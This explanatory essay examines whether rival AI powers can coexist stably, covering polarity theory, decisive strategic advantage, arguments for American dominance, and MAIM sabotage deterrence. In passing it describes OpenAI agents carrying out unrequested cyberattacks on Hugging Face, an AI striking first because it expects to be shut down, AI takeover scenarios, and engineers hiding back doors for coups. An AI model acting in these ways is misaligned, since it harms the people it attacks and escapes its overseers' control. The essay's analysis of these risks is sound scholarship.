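# Whether a world of rival AI powers is stable, and the pressure on states to seek dominance

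## What the question asks, and three meanings of stability

Writers on international relations and AI governance ask whether a world of rival AI powers would be stable. In such a world, two or more states would each direct many highly capable AI systems, and none could dictate to the others. The most likely pair is the United States and China. Writers disagree about whether two such states could coexist permanently, or whether fear or ambition would push one of them to seek an advantage that the other could never undo.

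Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes an AI world dominated by two countries. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of computing power for AI, and China had about 15 percent. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to become AI powers too, but Segal thinks they may never catch up if building models still requires huge amounts of energy and capital and AI begins to speed up its own improvement.

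### The terms

A *principal* is the state, company or person whose instructions a set of AI systems should follow. If an army uses AI agents to plan its supply convoys, the state behind that army is their principal. All the AI systems that work for one principal make up its *AI clan*, a convenient label rather than an established term. Most members of a clan would be copies of a few models, so a clan could grow as fast as its principal could find computers to run it. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* presents an older, related idea about software copies of human brains. It argues that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The argument applies to copies of a language model only by analogy.

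Treating each state as a single actor is a simplification. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them, and they do not always agree with those officials. After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, even though the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude in its operations in Iran.

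*Polarity* is the distribution of power among states. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) gives examples of the usual three types. Europe before the First World War was multipolar, with three or more powers of similar rank. The world was bipolar during the Cold War, when two fairly even powers dominated, and unipolar after 1991, when no state could challenge the United States. Some scholars measure polarity by whether one state, two together, or three or more together hold half of the system's military, economic, industrial and demographic resources. This measure is less precise than it sounds, since three analyses of 1919 give three different answers. *Assumption Testing* describes the world as a whole as moving towards an "unbalanced" multipolarity, in which a few states lead a wider field. A world can therefore have two poles in AI and several in everything else.

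Writers on AI safety use the same words differently. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term "multipolar scenario" into that field, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, defines it as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. By that definition, the Cold War and the 1990s were both multipolar. The difference matters because a political scientist's unipolar world still has independent states in it. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) stresses that the strongest state in such a world cannot control all the others. If it could control their behavior abroad, it would be a hegemon, and Monteiro's theory of unipolar politics would no longer apply.

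Bostrom coined the word *singleton* for a world with someone in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A singleton could end problems that rivals cannot solve separately, such as arms races, but nothing outside it could correct it if it went bad. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may leave. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating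 life would eventually form a singleton, but warned that either creating one by force, against opponents with real power, or trying to prevent one could do serious harm.

The quickest way to a singleton is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all its rivals combined. Whether a capability gives its holder that lead depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

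Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, offer a simple model of when a lead becomes decisive. They wrote it for rival AI systems, but the arithmetic suits states as well. Let the follower begin a time *LT* (the lag) behind the leader. The leader needs a time *AT* to prepare an attack, and the follower needs *DT* to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

AT < LT + DT

In one of the model's examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack takes about 6 and the defence about 3, and the leader wins almost every time. In another, the lag is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defence 3, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3 percent. The model assumes that the leader strikes as soon as it can and that a successful attack permanently disempowers its victim, which are strong assumptions for two governments with nuclear weapons. But the examples still show that a lead of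 six months means little without knowing how quickly each side could turn its AI into an attack or a defence.

An *intelligence explosion* could turn a short lead into a long one. It is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the work of improving AI, as when a coding system helps to build a better one, which then builds the next one sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. It also reports the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they change anything. If the explosion did come, governments would have little time to deliberate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) expects the resulting problems to arrive far faster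 than existing institutions were designed to handle.

Two terms come from the nuclear age. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides it, because the submarine can still fire after an enemy has destroyed every base on land. A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. For example, if a state uses AI to build a missile shield purely to protect its cities, its rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate, and so builds more missiles.

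### Three tests that can come apart

Calling a world of rival AI powers "stable" may mean that neither side can gain by a bid for dominance, that no war breaks out, or that humans stay in charge of their AI systems. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: a rival gets ahead for good, the race sets off a war, or people lose control of AI altogether. These correspond closely to failures of the three kinds of stability.

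A world can be stable in one sense but not in another. Suppose an intelligence explosion gives one state such a large lead that its rival gives in because resisting seems pointless. There has been no fighting, and human officials still command the winner's AI. But the bid for dominance succeeded, so the old balance was not stable in the first sense. The new order might still be very durable. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology could last forever.

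The two states may still fight even if both have secure second-strike forces and neither could gain from a bid for dominance. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that two governments could judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to win. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war. Such a war could kill tens of millions of people even if humans stayed in charge of every AI system.

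In the last case, two evenly matched states keep the peace for decades, but each hands more of its research, economy and military planning to its AI clan because the other is doing the same. Eventually the AI systems pursue goals that neither government chose, and neither government can stop them. Someone looking only at relations between the two states would have called this world stable throughout.

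The tests affect one another. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, fighting now because they expected the balance to get worse. A bid for dominance that looks likely to succeed can therefore cause a war before it succeeds. They also describe a security dilemma between humans and AI. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Both could then have reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

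A world that is safer by one test can also be less safe by another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask the reader to imagine that each new AI system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a one in ten chance that it shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore lean towards many AIs, though they concede that this could also bring long and pointless wars among AI systems, with humans as the civilian casualties. The thought experiment assumes that the chances are independent, which is doubtful for AI clans. If most of a clan's members are copies of one model, they will share that model's flaws.

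### The older dispute over how many powers keep the peace

Political scientists argued about how the number of great powers affects stability long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Kenneth Waltz (1964) argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. According to Wayman's summary of the reasoning in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), second-strike forces deterred the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, and each was strong enough to restrain its own allies, as Washington restrained Britain and France when they seized the Suez Canal in 1956. On this view, governments miscalculate when they have more powers to watch. Waltz (2000) made a similar point, arguing that competition among many powers is more complicated because it is harder to judge their relative strength.

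Deutsch and Singer (1964) reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. Part of their reasoning was that with more powers, each government has less attention to spare for an arms race with any one rival. Two powers form a single pair and direct all their suspicion at each other, whereas five powers form ten pairs. Opponents on one issue also become partners on another. In their model, however, even a multipolar balance eventually destroys itself, though more slowly than a tight bipolar one.

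*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that a unipolar world was stable because the United States was too powerful for any other state to hope to win a contest for leadership, and had the means and motive to calm quarrels among the rest. Monteiro agrees that a unipolar world rules out war between great powers, but objects that many other wars remain possible. The United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War.

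Some of this disagreement is over what "stability" means. According to Monteiro, Waltz first defined it as both durability and peaceful adjustment, later kept only durability, and in 1993 called combining the two an error. Wohlforth's definition included peace again. Monteiro dropped the term and wrote about durability and peace separately.

The historical evidence does not settle the debate either. Wayman tested the rival claims on data from 1816 to 1965 and found some support for each side. Wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. War was more likely when states were divided into two hostile alliances, but only in the twentieth century. The Stimson Center finds that wars are more frequent under multipolarity but tend to be civil wars and small conflicts. It cautions that few past systems were not multipolar, which limits the comparison.

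For AI powers, Wayman's distinction between power and alliances is probably the most useful part of this literature. Two states could be far ahead in AI without the rest of the world dividing into two camps, and countries on good terms with both could still mediate. Waltz's argument is weaker here because it needs retaliation to be certain. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or perfect missile defence, although the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts. Wohlforth's peace depends on a leading state that cannot simply take control of the others, but a decisive strategic advantage would let it do so. Wayman, Waltz and Wohlforth had no reason to ask whether humans would stay in charge.

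### Five views and four disputes

Some writers expect a single state to dominate, and think it matters enormously which one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe that states can keep rivals level by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others hold that several AI powers can coexist because no lead will be decisive. Supporters of a moratorium on developing superintelligence argue that only an enforced agreement is stable. Still others expect AI systems to end up in control, whichever state develops superintelligence first.

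The disagreement is over four questions. Can a lead in AI become decisive before rivals catch up? Would the trailing state go to war to stop the leader? When does a state benefit from racing, and when from stopping? Are the US and Chinese governments in fact seeking dominance?

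## The view that one state will come to dominate, and that it matters which

People who expect a single state to dominate reason from a prediction about AI research to a judgement about politics. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) collects published statements of this view and calls it the "dominance doctrine". It contrasts this with an "extinction doctrine", whose holders expect people to lose control of superintelligence, and a "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to take over much human work but leave states and economies recognisable. The survey comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture. It is unsympathetic to the dominance doctrine but sets out the steps of the argument in a clear order.

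### From faster research to one winner

The argument begins with an intelligence explosion, in which human skill would no longer limit the pace of AI research. Even a shortage of chips or energy might ease if AI could design more efficient chips and help produce them faster.

Holders of the doctrine next expect a small lead to become a large one, because the state with the better AI also has the better AI researchers. For that to happen, the leader must improve at a faster rate, since a follower improving at the same rate would stay the same number of months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives one reason why it might. A company with more computing power, or *compute*, can run more experiments and so find more ways to train models efficiently.

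For one state to dominate, a large lead in AI must then become military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition, twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq in military technology, crushed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead. He expected superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's twenty or thirty. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison also depends on his claim that AI could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces.

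Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar scenario in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

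People who hold this view do not expect a balance between rivals to last if power can shift this fast. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, calls it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. The balance would survive only if no state ever gained a large enough lead to disarm its rivals, or if every state that did chose not to disarm them.

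Similar reasoning has failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a return to barbarism after a collapse in population, or a single world government. None of them happened. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and neither side had built a reliable shield against missiles. A believer in the dominance doctrine can answer that the nuclear balance held because military technology stopped changing so quickly, and that AI would speed it up again. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on how much AI speeds up weapons development, since there is no general rule that a rivalry must end with a winner.

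The last step in the argument is that if one state is going to win, it should be a democracy. Anthropic's main reason is that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator with a robotic army and police force would face no more coups or uprisings and could rule permanently. On this view, democracy's great merit is that it can discover and correct its mistakes. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies rather than coexistence. If that is true, American restraint would only change who wins. Much of the case for seeking a lead therefore depends on a claim about the Party's intentions.

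### What they want the United States to do

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead, partly for safety. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months checking that its AI was under control, while a country with a two-month lead would have no time to spare. He doubted that an early treaty could hold, because either side could gain a decisive lead through a secret crash programme. Instead, he proposed that Washington offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee against interference in its affairs. Amadori and colleagues note that people who favour this course regard it as the best available chance, but do not confidently predict that the democracies will win.

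Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, based a policy programme on the same outlook. The company estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's, but admitted that such estimates were uncertain. The gap in chips was much wider. Anthropic cited a forecast that China's Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

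According to Anthropic, Chinese companies stayed close despite having fewer chips because they had talented researchers and got around American restrictions. It says they smuggled in advanced US chips or used them remotely in foreign data centres, and trained their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called *distillation*. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

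The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed these routes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Other countries build their economies on American AI, and the United States can press Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. In the other, Washington has left the routes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is faster to use them in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have got further into critical infrastructure abroad, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world.

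To bring about the favourable version, Anthropic asks the US government to tighten controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and the use of foreign data centres. It also wants the government to make clear in legislation that unauthorised distillation is illegal, help American companies detect it, and promote exports of American AI. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company was pressing for tighter controls again in July. These measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) calls distillation a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security.

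Anthropic describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Yet in its favourable scenario, the lead attracts allies, who extend it further. If this cycle worked as described, China might never catch up, and the lack of a formal finish line would do little to reassure Beijing.

Anthropic also makes a safety argument that applies even if no country comes to dominate. It argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for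 American models. These figures are some evidence about protection against misuse, but little evidence about which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

In his June essay, Amodei describes the eventual winner as a coalition. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another against hostile AI. Members would remain sovereign but would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage, and ideally the whole world would join. If some regimes refused, the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" them.

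### Slowing down while staying ahead

In January 2026 Amodei still believed that slowing AI development was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). By September he had changed his mind. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

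Amodei proposes three measures. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

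Amodei argues in the essay, as Shultz quotes it, that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if those projects kept control of their AI, China could then dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

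Amodei thus treats a lead as time the United States can use to work on safety, but the lead looks too short. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but in May his own company described the American lead as "at least several months". Unless the lead grows or China slows down too, the United States can get only part of the time he wants. This helps to explain why he urges Washington in the same essay not to sell China chips or chipmaking equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and still wanted to work with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

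Some critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think his plan gives away too much to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies in effect that the months matter less than the chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI improves, countries can increasingly use compute to run AI researchers in laboratories and AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. A country could slow its most advanced research and still keep its advantage in compute. Parrack acknowledges possible weak points, such as export controls failing or China pooling its compute in a way that American companies could not match.

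China's reasons to cooperate are less clear. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay within two days, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei argues in the same essay that China should accept limits on AI and that it must never catch up, which gives Beijing an obvious reason to be suspicious of the limits.

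Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead in AI" means. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. An advantage becomes dangerous when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and when it lasts longer than the interval between two model releases. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. Amodei's argument allows for both China losing control of its AI and China using it to dominate, but both possibilities apply equally to the United States.

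### One writer's odds

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives numbers for the chances of success, which most of these statements leave vague. The writer supposes that the leading project either bids for sole dominance or aims at a shared outcome, in which no nation has a decisive strategic advantage through at least the end of the century. Either attempt can end in catastrophe, which here means that humanity is dead or permanently disempowered.

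| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it does so | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole dominance | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| A shared outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The probability of catastrophe is the remaining 7/12, or about 58 percent. Most of this comes from failed bids for dominance, which have a probability of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Failed attempts at a shared outcome add 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. On the same figures, the chance of catastrophe would be 75 percent if the leader were certain to bid for dominance and 25 percent if it were certain to aim for a shared outcome.

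These are one writer's guesses, with no data or formal model behind them. The writer gives dominance low odds because a hurried project would cut corners on safety, and its owners might misuse what they had built. The table omits the case where rivals discover a bid for dominance and turn it into a joint project, although the post describes that case. It also doesn't count a nuclear war as a catastrophe, because the writer expects civilisation to recover after decades or centuries and then face the same choice again.

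A commenter objected that the post assumes a state could gain a decisive advantage before AI itself threatened everyone. The writer replied that the most likely outcome is an AI takeover while the nations are still competing. To win, a state would need both a large secret lead and a way to control its AI, and the writer thinks it unlikely that any state would have both. Someone can therefore accept nearly every premise about speed and power and still conclude that a bid for dominance would probably end with no human winner.

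### What becomes of a loser with nuclear weapons

If one state did win, it would have to decide what to do about a rival that still had nuclear weapons. The bluntest answer, included in the survey by Amadori and colleagues, is that the winner could stop every other AI programme by threats or military action. Aschenbrenner's answer is a negotiated settlement, and Anthropic's is diplomatic leverage. China might refuse all of these if it could still retaliate; otherwise it would have to rely on the winner's goodwill.

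This is a *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Washington could offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits, but nothing would hold Washington to the bargain once China was helpless. Bauschard suggests that as the American lead grew, Beijing could see its chance to act running out. A promise of generous treatment later would have to outweigh the temptation to act before then.

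Katzke and Futerman make this the first part of a wider case against racing. Their title refers to the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb, which some Americans want to imitate for AI. They accept the race's premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, fairly rational and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that, if both premises are true, racing defeats its own purpose.

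A rival that understood the stakes would see another state's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might sabotage or attack it. Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race is close and victory is uncertain. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want would remove that last reason for rivals to hold back.

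Even without a war, the winner would have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that made it, though they don't estimate how likely a state is to lose control. An advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. Competition would leave less time to prepare for that risk. They conclude that informed states should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race.

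One reply, which Katzke and Futerman accept, is that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The lead Anthropic aims for, 12 to 24 months, is also shorter than the three-year gap that Amodei compares to Marines fighting swordsmen. But Anthropic wants the lead to keep growing, and Beijing could not be sure that it would stop short of three years.

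Another reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that mutual restraint would collapse because cheating would be so tempting. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary civilian AI. That looks harder in 2026, when companies use AI both to serve customers and to build the next generation of models. But doubts about a treaty do not make the race safer. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence will be decisive. Someone less certain can hope that Beijing is also unsure and will react slowly, though essays by American AI executives about military superiority make that less likely.

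### Who would hold power in the winning state

The case for a democratic victory assumes that the winner would remain a democracy, which Katzke and Futerman doubt. They argue that whoever controlled an AI that could overpower foreign armies would also have unprecedented power at home, and that the speed and secrecy required by a race would leave little room for public consent. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which a small group uses its control of a superintelligence to override every political and military authority. An engineer could prepare one by hiding a back door in the system.

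*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds that secrecy gives an advantage to governments willing to restrict their researchers' movements and communications around the clock. The contest might therefore favour the less free state, or reward a democracy for becoming less free. The paper notes that as AI takes over more of the work, a project could manage with very few people and would not need to confine them, but then fewer people would know what it was planning.

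Amodei's June essay warns that a government or company could seize power by surprise. He wants autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts and legislatures rather than obey every order, and he wants to ban their use against Americans at home. He would stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance, and would give anyone facing government action the right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. He also wants stronger checks on AI companies and cites as an example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

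Such rules would give soldiers, judges and citizens some way to resist an unlawful order, if the rules were in force before anyone had the power to ignore them. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in that time. A faster race would leave Congress even less time to pass them.

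## The view that threats of sabotage can keep rivals level

People who expect a single winner struggle to explain why a rival with nuclear weapons would let another state win. *Superintelligence Strategy* is a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before the rival could finish it. If both sides expected sabotage, neither would gain much by starting. That expectation is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

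### How the threat would work

A superintelligence project would endanger other countries whether its owner used the AI to dominate them or lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A rival would therefore want to stop the project even if it did not know which outcome to expect.

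Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion.

A state can respond to a rival's AI project in escalating steps. It can use espionage to learn how far the rival has got, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure around them. The most extreme step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are currently easy to attack. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

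Threats like these could start the war they are meant to prevent, so the plan includes precautions. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and look for ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. They would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Each side would deliberately leave its most valuable technology exposed, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

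Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer this to three other strategies:

- **Hands-off.** The government would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They think this would let dangerous capabilities reach terrorists and hostile states.
- **Moratorium.** States would halt development, perhaps once models showed hazardous abilities such as advanced hacking. They object that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that states would break a treaty that nobody could verify or enforce.
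- **Monopoly.** One project, such as an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, would gather the best researchers and chips. Satellites would spot it, and China would have every reason to attack it before it succeeded.

MAIM is closer to an enforced moratorium than this list suggests. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to frontier AI development, links the two in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM also relies on force, but it could begin without a treaty and would permit AI development that stopped short of a bid for dominance.

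### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why the timing matters. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and *I* the fixed cost of attacking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

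(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose that *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must exceed about 12. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize must exceed 910. Submarines that survive a first strike therefore make it safe for both sides to wait. Waiting is unsafe in the paper's model of an AI race because the state that comes second is left with almost nothing and so cannot punish the winner afterwards, and because both states are ruined if the winner's AI escapes control. The model assumes that the first state to control such an AI gains absolute domination, but a loser whose submarines were still at sea would be in a much better position.

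Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, thinks this difference counts against MAIM. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could get away with striking first, and that MAIM would make striking first a policy. Earlier, in April 2025, two AI policy researchers, Wildeford and Delaney, compared MAIM with MAD point by point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think MAD works because of seven features: a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time and easy to attribute; the ability to retaliate would survive it; retaliation would almost certainly succeed; the weapons do not launch themselves; and everyone understands all this. They judged four of these features missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful.

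Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because its purpose is to act earlier. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also say the victim need not know who attacked it, since the prospect of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. And they expect less of MAIM than people expect of MAD, since it need only hold for some years, until states can build a system they can verify.

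MAIM's proponents are right that it does not depend on surviving retaliation, but anonymity is a bigger problem than they allow. A government that does not know who is sabotaging its project, or why, cannot tell what it must stop doing to end the sabotage. It might also see sabotage where there was none. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether the break-in was an accident or the first step on the escalation ladder. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either. Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with, and the United States attacked because threats alone had not ended the programme.

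### A line that both sides recognise

For deterrence to work, the rival must know what it should not do. Hendrycks's clearest example is running thousands of AIs to do fully automated AI research.

In its essay, MIRI objects that a state that waited for this would be acting at the last possible moment, and might have very little time before the rival used its automated researchers to develop a decisive weapon. The rival could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Even a ban on developing the necessary abilities would be hard to define, because training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, and a company can improve the model further after the main training ends.

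Companies are already taking such steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. It is hard to say at what percentage China should have threatened to intervene. If the threat applied only to full autonomy, a company could automate nearly all of its research without triggering it.

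Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. Rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold. Governments could explain their limits through continuing talks, and a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless.

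The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a country loses little by leaving its rival's power grid alone. AI companies automate research because each step helps them compete, so they have a strong reason to go as close to a vague line as they can. MIRI's essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could see and enforce such a line more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. In September 2026, eighteen months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Chan and colleagues were still urging governments to clarify whether and how they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

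### Seeing the line crossed

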